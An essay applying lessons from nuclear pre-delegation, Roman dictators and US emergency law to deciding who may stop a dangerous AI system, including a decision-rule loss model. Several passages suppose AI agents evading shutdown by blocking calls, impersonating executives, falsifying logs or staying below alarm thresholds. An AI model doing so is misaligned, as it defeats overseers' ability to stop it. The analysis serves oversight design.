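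Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter of instructions to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, who keep it locked in a safe. A commander would open the letter only if a nuclear attack appeared to have destroyed the government. Prime ministers can reportedly order retaliation, forbid it, leave the choice to the commander or place the submarine under an ally's command. The navy destroys the letters unread when they are no longer needed.

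Each new prime minister has to write new letters, so the instructions, unlike Eisenhower's, can't remain in force after their author leaves office. But nobody reviews the letters, so if one were ambiguous, the first person to find out would be a submarine commander after a nuclear war.

Pre-delegation differs from the US president's sole authority, under which only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons and no adviser has to agree. Pre-delegation covers what happens when the president is dead or unreachable, and for years the United States had both arrangements. Wellerstein (2020) finds that practically every nuclear-armed state now gives the decision to a single head of state.

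Sole authority also depends on one person staying in contact. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, Reagan was separated from his military aide, and someone at the hospital threw away his clothes along with the card that carried his nuclear codes. The FBI later recovered the card. An AI company that let only its chief executive order a shutdown would have a clear rule, but nobody could give the order if the chief executive were out of contact.

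The reason for sole authority has also changed. Truman wanted to stop generals from using the bomb too readily. Knight-Boyle reports that the main argument for it today is that it lets the United States launch as fast as possible.

### The critics and the replies

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken compared nuclear alerts to the mobilisations of 1914. Each side's precautions would look to the other like preparations for an attack and prompt precautions in response, and leaders would lose the ability to slow the escalation. In peacetime the president's control mostly worked as a safety catch on weapons that many other people could physically fire, and an alert would start to release it. Feaver and Geers note that newer historical research casts doubt on how automatic the 1914 mobilisations were. That weakens the comparison more than Bracken's argument that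 alerts are dangerous, since they can be dangerous even if escalation is not automatic.

Blair, who had served as a missile launch officer, blamed the weakness of the command system. Since an attack could destroy the president's links to the forces within minutes, planners came to rely on firing quickly and on delegating authority. Blair wanted governments to take weapons off high alert so that nobody would need to decide so fast. Defenders of the alert posture replied that weapons that took longer to launch might tempt an enemy to strike first, and that a race to put them back on alert during a crisis could set off a war.

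Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined how organisations with many safeguards still have accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. A wiring fault made the wrong alarm sound at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, thinking war had started. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. An alarm meant to make the bases safer had caused the danger, even though the pilots followed their orders correctly.

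The usual reply is that the safeguards worked, since no accidental nuclear war followed. Sagan argues that near misses like this one show how much depended on luck. The record cannot settle the dispute, because the conditions for using pre-delegated authority never arose. Decades without misuse therefore do not show how commanders would have behaved if Washington had been destroyed.

Another criticism, raised by Feaver and Geers, is that a commander with pre-delegated authority could make an unauthorised launch look legitimate to everyone lower in the chain of command. To be able to act when all contact is lost, the commander must already have everything required to issue a valid order. Eisenhower's written conditions depended on the commander's willingness to follow them and did not physically restrain anyone.

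Vipin Narang adds in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* that a commander can have the ability to use nuclear weapons without the authority to do so. He argues that every nuclear state hands over that ability at some point, whatever its rules on who may order their use. States differ mainly in when they hand it over. Arceneaux argues that the danger to stability comes from handing it over early in a crisis. By that measure, the captains near Cuba were more dangerous than their oral instructions alone suggest, because they left port with the weapon and the means to fire it.

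### Authorising a launch and authorising a shutdown

Pre-delegation suits AI better than it suited nuclear weapons, mainly because an AI company can usually restart a model within hours, while nobody can call back a nuclear missile. Stopping a model by mistake normally loses money and interrupts service, whereas a mistaken launch could destroy a city. The company can therefore give the authority to more junior staff and let them act on weaker evidence.

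Eisenhower's rules followed the same logic, allowing the most freedom to shoot at bombers over the ocean and the least to attack the Soviet Union. In a cyberattack, Feaver and Geers would similarly let operators block malicious traffic at once, even without knowing who sent it. They would be much more careful about strikes on the attacker's computers, because those might also run something another country's hospitals depend on. An engineer could likewise have standing permission to pause an agent on the company's own servers, but not to break into somebody else's servers to delete an escaped copy.

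Some actions against an AI system are hard to reverse. Deleting the only copy of a model's weights is permanent, and pausing a system that controls a chemical plant could do damage that restarting it would not repair. A company should either leave such actions out of any standing permission or require a second person to approve them.

An AI company could also adapt the duty to seek the president first, provided it set a time limit. A night engineer could be required to phone the executive on call, but allowed to pause the model if nobody answered within five minutes. The authority would pass back once the executive was on the line, as under Eisenhower's instructions. The engineer would also need an account with the access to pause the model.

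Eisenhower's standard of proof would be a poor fit for AI crisis response. His commanders had to know that a nuclear attack had happened before they retaliated. If an engineer had to confirm that an agent had done harm before acting, the best time to act would already have passed. It is also usually safer to pause an agent when nobody can explain what it is doing, whereas the safest assumption when nobody could reach the president was usually that no launch order existed.

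AI systems could try to exploit the arrangement in ways that resemble a first strike. An agent that had broken into the company's messaging system might block the engineer's call, or impersonate the executive and cancel the pause. The engineer's authority should therefore not depend on a channel the agent can reach. An outsider who stole the engineer's credentials could also shut the model down, which would be expensive and disruptive but not catastrophic.

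Feaver and Geers explain that a government can help deter an enemy from attacking its leadership by revealing something about pre-delegation, but that revealing too much helps the enemy defeat the system. Britain acknowledges that its letters exist but keeps their contents secret. The United States hid nearly everything. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and Johnson denied during the 1964 election campaign that any such authority existed. American presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but they never published the nuclear ones.

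An AI company has much less to gain from that. Telling its staff, its cloud providers and the government who may stop which model doesn't make the model harder to stop. The company may have good reason to hide the exact alarm thresholds, because an agent or an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. But someone outside the small group that wrote the thresholds should be able to read them and check them against the models now in use. Furtherance kept China on its target list for years after the main war plan allowed China to be left out, and AI models change much faster than war plans did.

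## How emergency authority is limited and reviewed

Eisenhower's instructions specified when commanders could act and whom to call first, but had no outside review and stayed in force after he left office. States have good reason to be more careful, because emergency powers have almost always restricted individual rights, as Khakee notes in *Securing Democracy*, a comparison of European countries. Governments use eight main kinds of limit, usually several at once.

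### Eight kinds of limit

The trigger can be a fact that anyone can check, such as a 7 percent fall in a share index, or a judgement, such as whether there is "grave danger". Scope is what the holder may do with the authority, and to whom. For example, a governor might be allowed to suspend licensing rules for nurses after a hurricane but not to postpone an election.

The usual limit on duration is a sunset, a date on which the power or order ends unless somebody renews it. A sunset restrains the holder of the power much less if the holder can also renew it. Separation means that one person declares the emergency and a different person gains power from it. Some schemes also require someone other than the holder to declare the emergency over.

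A duty to report requires someone using emergency authority to tell a named body, by a deadline, what they have done. For example, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. A report doesn't stop an action by itself, but it informs people who could challenge it.

A court can overturn an emergency measure because there was no emergency, because the law does not allow that particular measure, or because the official did not follow the procedure. Judges are usually much more willing to rule on the last two grounds. When the US Supreme Court ended President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills in 1952, it held that no law gave him the power and did not rule on how dangerous a steel strike would have been.

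Compensation covers losses that an emergency action imposes on people, even if the action was lawful. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese army. Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the government owed the owners compensation, but Parliament cancelled the debt the following year with a retroactive law.

Personal liability means that officials can be made to pay damages or be punished for their own actions. In 1799, George Little, an American navy captain, seized a Danish ship under orders that went beyond what an act of Congress allowed. The Supreme Court held in 1804 that Little owed the owners damages even though he had followed orders. Congress later reimbursed him, so the government that had issued the orders bore the cost.

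### The Roman dictatorship

*Crisis Government*, an encyclopedia article, describes the Roman Republic's temporary dictator as the most elaborate ancient attempt to build emergency rule into a constitution. Rome normally had two consuls, each of whom could block the other. In a crisis the Senate asked a consul to name a dictator, and by custom he named someone other than himself. The appointment stated the dictator's task, which was often to fight a war but could be to hold an election or even to drive a nail into a temple wall to ward off plague.

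A Roman dictator was supposed to resign when his task was done, and could serve six months at most. No colleague could veto his orders. But the consuls and the Senate stayed in place, and the Senate still controlled public money.

In the most famous case, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, rescued a surrounded army, and resigned on the sixteenth day. The historian Livy, who tells the story, wrote more than four centuries later, so the details are doubtful. Livy also describes how Gaius Maenius, who became dictator in 314 BC to investigate conspiracies in the city of Capua, extended the inquiry to politicians in Rome. They accused him in turn, and he resigned to stand trial, where the court acquitted him.

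The Romans also faced the problem of an unreachable official. In 217 BC, Hannibal's army had killed one consul and cut Rome off from the other, so nobody in the city could lawfully name a dictator. An assembly of citizens elected Fabius Maximus instead.

Rome stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office 120 years later, after capturing the city in a civil war. A new law made him dictator with no time limit "to write laws and settle the state", a task with no obvious end. It also approved everything he had already done. Sulla had hundreds of opponents killed without trial and rewrote the constitution, then gave up power voluntarily within about three years.

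Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days and was for holding elections. He later received the office for a year, then for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life. After his assassination that March, Mark Antony had a law passed abolishing the dictatorship.

The written limits on Roman dictators, including the six-month term, failed because no one could enforce them, not because they were badly drafted. Sulla and Caesar each had an army that was loyal to him personally, so no institution in Rome could refuse them new laws removing the limits. The early dictators had commanded citizens who went home after the campaign, and had then gone back to being one senator among hundreds.

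### Theories of emergency power

Until the French Revolution, most political writers admired the Roman dictatorship. Schmitt (1926) observes in *Dictatorship* that they treated it as an essential part of a free republic. Modern theorists disagree about whether a constitutional state can have anything like it.

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, thought it could. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) starts from the premise that democracies design their ordinary procedures for peacetime, so in a severe crisis they must concentrate power or risk destruction. *Book Reviews and Notices*, a review of the book, explains that Rossiter studied Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States and derived eleven axioms for starting, running and ending such a regime. The main ones are that:

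- the regime must be indispensable to preserving the constitutional order;
- the people who will hold the power must not decide when it starts or ends;
- nobody should start it without arranging how it will end;
- every use of the power needs a legal basis, and no measure should be permanent;
- the holders must answer for everything they did.

Weimar Germany shows that a state can meet such conditions on paper and still lose control of emergency powers. Article 48 of its constitution let the president issue emergency decrees, and parliament could revoke them. When parliament did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg used a separate power to dissolve it, and his government reissued the decrees within days. In February 1933, with Hitler as chancellor, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties that remained in force until 1945. Rossiter, who knew this history, conceded that no constitutional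 government had ever used emergency powers without being permanently changed to some degree, always towards a stronger state.

In a 1921 book, the German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished two kinds of dictatorship. A commissarial dictator holds a commission under the existing constitution and suspends parts of it to save it. A sovereign dictator claims to act for the people and sets the constitution aside to make a new one. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus was the first kind, and the French revolutionary convention of the 1790s was the second.

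Schmitt's distinction is hard to apply because it depends on the dictator's purpose, and Sulla also claimed to be saving the republic. Schmitt's own career is another reason to doubt it, since he joined the Nazi party in 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political rivals the following year. But the distinction suggests a test that does not require knowing the holder's purpose, which is whether the holder may change the rules on their own appointment, term and review.

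Ackerman (2004), an American legal scholar writing after the September 11 attacks, worried less about dictators than about a cycle in which each attack produces more repressive laws. Ackerman argued that the legislature has to break this cycle because courts are too deferential in a panic. Under Ackerman's proposal, the president could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of legislators could then continue the emergency for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60 percent, then 70, then 80. At the 80 percent threshold, 21 of the 100 US senators could end an emergency by voting against its extension. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 percent.

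Such a scheme could end emergency powers before a real emergency is over, for instance if a fifth of the legislators stood to gain from a government failure. The title of Vermeule's (2011) reply, *Self-Defeating Proposals*, points to another difficulty. If legislators are too frightened or too weak to restrain a president during a crisis, it is hard to see why they would pass a law that limits the president, or keep it the first time it causes difficulty. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposed any separate constitutional regime for emergencies.

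Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, prefers to leave the law unchanged in emergencies. If a catastrophe requires an official to break the law, the official should do so openly, then ask the public or the legislature for approval. An official who does not get approval faces the ordinary penalties. In 1807, after a British warship attacked an American one, President Jefferson bought military supplies with money that Congress had not appropriated. He told Congress when it met, and it approved the spending. Gross argues that not knowing whether approval will come makes officials think hard before acting, while stretching the law to cover the emergency would permanently weaken it.

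Approval after the fact requires officials to admit what they did, and many would rather hide it. At Fukushima, the plant manager, Yoshida, kept the seawater flowing but told headquarters in Tokyo he had stopped it. Approval can also be a weak check. The Roman assembly that approved Sulla's past acts met in a city his army had captured. A frightened majority may also readily approve what officials did to an unpopular minority.

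Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), doubt that any of these legal designs does much to restrain presidents. In their view, only the executive has the information and speed to handle a crisis, so legislators delegate broad powers to it, as Congress did after the September 11 attacks and during the financial crisis of 2008, and judges defer. They argue that politics restrains presidents instead, because presidents need public support and want to win elections.

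But the public can only punish what it knows about, and it learns much of this because the law requires the government to publish orders, report to legislators and answer lawsuits. Elections are also years apart. Half a century of evidence from the United States can help answer whether legislatures and courts do as little as Posner and Vermeule expect.

### The National Emergencies Act in practice

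Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control presidents' use of emergency powers. The president must announce each declaration publicly, it expires after a year by default, and Congress has a procedure for ending it early, according to *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* in The Preamble. The president must also name the powers to be used and report on spending. The Act does not define an emergency. The powers come from more than 130 provisions in other laws, covering matters such as bank accounts and communications networks.

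The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, counted 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest has lasted 47 years. President Carter declared it in November 1979, when Iran was holding American hostages. Iran released them in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025).

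That case is not unusual. Six emergencies from before 2000 were still in force in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The emergency declared after the September 11 attacks was renewed again this September, as Zhang reported in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026).

The one-year sunset has mostly become a formality. In January 2026, a single notice renewed five declarations, according to AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026). One of the Iran emergencies even lapsed by accident, the Brennan Center found. President Obama's government issued the 2017 renewal in January, two months early, and the next renewal did not come until March 2018. By then the emergency had technically been expired for two months, but the government renewed it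 as if it were still in effect.

Another declaration, from August 2001, kept export controls in force after the law authorizing them had lapsed. Congress passed a new export-control law in 2018, but the president was still renewing the emergency in 2025.

Congress was supposed to be the stronger check. The Act originally let the two houses end an emergency by majority vote without the president's agreement, and required them to consider doing so every six months. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such votes to override the executive, so ending an emergency now requires a law that the president can veto.

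For more than 40 years neither house voted on ending an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution. Under the present law 34 senators can sustain a veto and so keep an emergency going for as long as the president wants it, whereas under Ackerman's scheme 21 senators could eventually stop one.

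Presidents have also started declaring emergencies more often. Between 1981 and January 2025, they declared about seven per four-year term, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). The Brennan Center lists eleven from January 2025 to June 2026. Trump declared another in August over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026).

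The total of 51 makes the situation sound worse than it is. Most of these emergencies are sanctions programmes that freeze the property of foreign governments, criminals or officials, and many have broad support. An American with no dealings in Sudan will not notice the Sudan emergency of 1997. The problem is that presidents can use the same law, with the same weak checks, for much more contentious actions.

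Somin argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) that presidents have too often tried to turn emergency powers into unlimited authority. He and Joshua Braver, another law professor, would let a declaration last only 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, unless Congress passed a law to continue it. The Brennan Center proposes 30 days. Under either rule, congressional inaction would end an emergency instead of letting it continue. In a forthcoming chapter, summarised in *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), Braver and Somin add that new legislation will not be enough unless judges are willing to question the president's judgement.

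### The ruling against emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The ruling covered two sets of tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The judges did not defer to the president on one of his most important policies, which counts against Posner and Vermeule's argument.

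The Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law never allows tariffs, even in an emergency, so the justices did not have to decide whether a trade deficit is an emergency. The emergency declaration stayed in effect, and Trump renewed it a month after the ruling.

The ruling was also slow. A trade court rejected the tariffs in May 2025 and an appeals court agreed in August, but both let the government keep collecting them during the appeals. Importers had paid over $130 billion by the time the Supreme Court ruled, and the government imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

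Posner and Vermeule could fairly point to those replacements, but the Court had still moved the president to a much tighter law. The earlier power had no fixed ceiling, whereas this law caps the tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

A tariff challenge can wait a year for a ruling because the government can refund the money. If a government ordered an AI company to take a model offline and the company won in court a year later, its customers might already have left and a newer model might have made the old one worthless. The company would need a hearing within days, or compensation.

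### Emergency constitutions compared

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) report in *Emergencies* that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They compared how countries with different provisions fared after natural disasters, which is a good test because a government can't cause an earthquake to get emergency powers. If extra power helps governments respond, countries whose constitutions give the executive more of it should lose fewer lives.

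Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died, controlling for the severity of the disaster. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

I would not read this as proof that emergency powers kill people.

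Countries that give the executive sweeping powers may also have weaker public services, which would raise the death toll regardless of the constitution. The measure also covers only the constitution's text. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a book from the same research, explains that this leaves out powers granted by ordinary statutes, the source of nearly all American emergency powers. Still, the results count against the assumption that a more powerful executive will handle a disaster better.

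Governments also break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because an extra requirement gives a government one more rule to break, or because a government in a hurry skips a step it thinks it can't complete in time.

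Either way, the finding is a reason not to require many approvals before the first action. Ackerman's sequence avoids this by making emergency authority easy to obtain for the first days and harder to extend each time.

### A checklist for any scheme

The limits on emergency authority should match the power it grants. An engineer's authority to pause one agent for 30 minutes needs a clear trigger and a prompt review, but involving a court would only hinder the response. A government order that closes a model to everyone for months needs all eight limits.

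The trigger for emergency powers needs particular care with AI. Frazier warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make these powers normal before an actual emergency occurs. A scheme can address much of this problem by allowing only short, reversible actions when danger is only suspected, and requiring stronger evidence for anything longer.

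| Limit | Question to ask | Sign of a weak limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Could someone other than the holder check, from records made at the time, that it occurred? | The rule leaves "emergency" undefined |
| Scope | Which actions may the holder take, against which systems or people? | The holder may change the rules on their own appointment, term or review |
| Duration | At what hour does the authority end, and who can extend it? | The holder can renew it alone, or declare a new emergency to restart the clock |
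| Separation | Who declares the emergency, who can end it, and who stands in if they are unreachable? | The holder can dismiss or disable the people who are supposed to end it |
| Duty to report | Who must hear what was done, on what evidence, and by when? | Only the holder's own staff see the report |
| Court or other outside review | Can the reviewer decide whether the danger was real, and rule before the order expires? | The order stays in force through a year of appeals |
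| Compensation | Who pays people who lost money through a false stop? | The cost falls on whoever happened to be using the system |
| Personal liability | Does the rule protect honest mistakes and punish concealment? | The person who acted pays for a reasonable error, or nobody answers for a deliberate abuse |

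## One decision-maker or several

The limits in the checklist suit a group as well as one person, so they do not settle which of the two should hold the authority to stop an AI system. The argument for naming one person in advance has four premises:

1. Harm from a dangerous AI system grows faster than a group can decide.
2. One trained person judges alarms accurately enough.
3. The organisation can undo a mistaken stop at tolerable cost.
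4. The limits on that person's authority, and the review afterwards, will hold.

If the first premise is false, there is time to ask a group. If the second or third is false, quick decisions will do a lot of damage. If the fourth is false, temporary authority may become permanent. The first three involve quantities, so a simple model can show how much speed and accuracy are enough and how much harm from mistakes is tolerable.

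### How the decision rule changes the errors

People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that an organisation's structure affects how those individual errors add up. In its terms, a project in a hierarchy goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one member's approval is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, which accept a project if at least a set number of members approve. Raising that number keeps out more bad projects but also more good ones.

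For an AI alarm, the "project" is a proposal to stop the system. Rejecting a good proposal is a missed stop, and accepting a bad one is a false stop. If everyone must agree, there will be few false stops but many missed ones. Letting anyone stop the system has the opposite effect. The always/never problem of nuclear command is a similar trade-off.

Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is best in one special case, where each member is equally prone to both errors and a randomly chosen project would on average break even. They discussed delay only briefly. In an AI emergency it matters a great deal, so the formula below includes it:

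Expected loss per alarm = q[(1 − d)H + dLt] + (1 − q)fC

Here q is the chance that the alarm is real, d is the chance of stopping a real danger, and f is the chance of stopping a safe system. H is the harm of a missed stop, L is the harm per hour of delay, t is the number of hours taken, and C is the harm of a false stop. The first half of the formula covers real dangers, which do damage even when somebody eventually stops them, and the second half covers false alarms.

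Suppose that one alarm in twenty is real (q = 0.05) and that failing to stop a dangerous system costs 100 units, where a unit could be a million dollars. Three judges make errors independently. Each has an 80 percent chance of recognising a real danger and a 10 percent chance of wanting to stop a safe system. Stopping the system takes half an hour if there is only one judge or if any of the three can stop it alone. Assembling a majority takes 12 hours.

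If any one of three judges can stop a system, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 10 percent chance of stopping a safe system, all three will miss a real danger 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But at least one will stop a safe system 27.1 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). If stopping required a majority, the judges would miss more real dangers but make far fewer false stops.

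| Rule | d | f | t | Loss if L = 2, C = 1 | Loss if L = 2, C = 20 | Loss if L = 5, C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three may stop | 0.992 | 0.271 | 0.5 | **0.347** | 5.239 | 5.313 |
| A single judge decides | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.135 | 2.940 | **3.000** |
| Two of three must agree | 0.896 | 0.028 | 12 | 1.622 | **2.127** | 3.740 |

When a false stop does little harm, any one of the judges should be able to stop the system. When it does a lot of harm and the danger grows slowly, it is worth waiting for a majority to agree. When it does a lot of harm and the danger grows quickly, it is best to leave the decision to a single judge.

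Ignoring every alarm would lose 5 units on average, so when a false stop loses 20, letting any one of three people stop the system is slightly worse than having no alarm. When a false stop loses only 1, automatically pausing the system half an hour after every alarm would lose 1.0, which is a smaller loss than with a single judge.

The single judge's advantage depends heavily on how much harm delay does. If each hour of delay does 2 units of harm, one judge is the best of the three rules only when a false stop does between about 5.9 and 8.1 units. If each hour does 5 units, that range widens to between about 5.8 and 31. The proportion of real alarms also matters. At 5 units an hour, the any-one rule would beat both others if one alarm in six were real instead of one in twenty.

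All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them for AI incidents. The formula also assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm, whereas an agent that copies itself or steals credentials may do more damage in its sixth hour than in its first. If L were 10, the formula would assign 120 units of harm to a 12-hour delay, more than to never stopping the system, so anyone using it should cap the harm from delay at H.

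Assuming that a stop order always works is a larger simplification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that shutdown requires people to spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 retained. For physical harms and AI agents, mostly the technical means to stop the system were missing, and naming a decision-maker would not have supplied them.

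### Whether harm outruns a group

Some failures happen too fast for one person to respond, let alone a group. Perez describes an agent that sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Only an automatic limit would help in that case. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face breach and now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

Other failures leave plenty of time. An assistant may drift from its task in small steps that each look sensible. In one experiment that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps ahead. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. The company has also conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging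 Face breach*, 2026). Even the 12-hour majority in the example could have acted in time if somebody had convened it when such an alert arrived. The estimate of more than a day is OpenAI's own, made after it knew what to look for, but it suggests that slow group decisions were not the main problem.

A defender of the single decision-maker can reply that nobody knows at the start which kind of failure they face, so a group that assumes it has a day may have only an hour. This is a good reason to let one person act first, but a deadline such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule would also address the problem. The countdown may start late, because the company designed its monitoring tools to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But once the alert arrived, a group could follow the same rule, and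 disagreement among its members could delay the pause by no more than half an hour.

A deadline causes more false stops, because a group that runs out of time has to pause systems it might have cleared an hour later. The first premise is therefore most convincing when a danger grows over minutes or hours and a pause is too disruptive to impose whenever people are unsure.

### Whether one person is accurate enough

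An 80 percent chance of recognising a real danger may be too high an estimate for a night engineer who gets one serious alarm a year. Perez summarises research showing that people tend to trust automated systems even when those systems are wrong, and lose concentration when they watch a process that rarely needs them.

Recognising a danger is also different from acting on it. Under the rules, airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if the plane is misaligned or at the wrong speed. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that they do so only about 3 percent of the time, although they have the authority and the means. An AI company that measured its engineers' accuracy in a written test could badly overestimate how often they would actually stop a model.

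The quality of a single judge also varies with who holds the job. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the authority to appoint them is more centralised. In the formula, a single judge's expected loss depends only on the average d and f, so this variation doesn't change it. But a company that has a poor judge on duty during its worst incident may not survive long enough to benefit from a better one.

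But it may be easier to improve one judge than to assemble three. If training raised d from 0.8 to 0.9 and halved f to 0.05, the single judge's loss in the second case would fall from 2.940 to 1.495, below the majority's 2.127. A company can also train several people to that standard and put one on each shift. Reaching that standard seems achievable for the few alarms the company can foresee and rehearse, but much less plausible for an alarm that nobody has seen before.

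### When judges make the same mistakes

The example favors groups by assuming that the judges' errors are independent. Three engineers who read the same log will all be wrong if an agent has falsified it. In the extreme case where all three always agree, a majority is no more accurate than one person but still takes 12 hours. The majority's loss in the second case then rises from 2.127 to 3.860, which is higher than the single judge's loss.

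Perfect agreement has the opposite effect on the any-one rule when false stops carry a large loss. In the second case, the rule's loss falls from 5.239 to 2.940, the same as for a single judge, because the three judges no longer raise separate false alarms. When false stops carry a small loss, perfect agreement removes the benefit of the extra judges, who would otherwise catch dangers that the first one missed.

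Shared errors are a particular problem if the judges are AI models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends the work of Sah and Stiglitz to judges whose errors are correlated. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When the same model judged a case several times, the median correlation between its underlying judgements was 1.00, so asking again added almost nothing. Between openly available models from different families, the average correlation was still about 0.6.

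At that level, their formula implies that a majority of infinitely many judges, each right 80 percent of the time, would still be wrong about 14 percent of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would approach zero. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that AI agents that discuss a question before voting may drift towards what the others seem to think, even if it is wrong. A company that uses AI monitors as judges should therefore use different models, give them different evidence where it can, and collect their votes before they see one another's answers.

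Li and Hai also tested setting the number of votes required according to how serious each type of error is. Compared with a simple majority, this reduced the loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale, even when the calculation wrongly assumed that the judges' errors were independent. Accounting for the correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. The tasks were benchmarks with known answers, which are very different from a real emergency, but the result suggests that a company can gain a lot from a suitable voting rule before it has measured how its judges' errors are related.

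The any-one rule can fail differently, because people may wait for each other. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Everyone present had permission to press the stop button. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but the first shows that giving more people permission to stop a process doesn't necessarily raise the chance that somebody will.

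### What a mistaken stop costs

The third premise is easiest to accept for a short pause during development. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, so at least one developer can tolerate a fairly long pause of that kind. The premise is harder to accept for a model that hospitals or banks rely on every hour. In the most extreme case, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power and other critical infrastructure to stop a system that threatens human existence, and accepts that the collateral damage would be catastrophic. Nobody could undo such a shutdown without intolerable losses.

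Stopping a process can also create danger. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. When its lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. As Perez explains, this left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone. It rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a company's records could leave them unsafe, with half in the old system and half in the new one.

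Some losses also continue after a shutdown ends. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company's customers could move to a competitor during a long shutdown and never return.

These costs matter most if many people are each allowed to stop the system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each follows their own judgement, the action is taken more often than is best. The one who acts is often the person who most overestimates its benefits. With the error rate in the example, if any one of 3 people could stop the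 system, they would stop a safe system in 27 percent of false alarms. This rises to 65 percent with 10 people and 88 percent with 20.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position lean towards conforming with the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that they concede the historical record does not clearly support this. People who acted without general approval have often turned out to be right. For AI incidents, it is probably better to make the action smaller. If any engineer can pause one agent for half an hour, a mistaken pause may do so little harm that its frequency does not matter, whereas closing a model to all its users needs a stricter rule.

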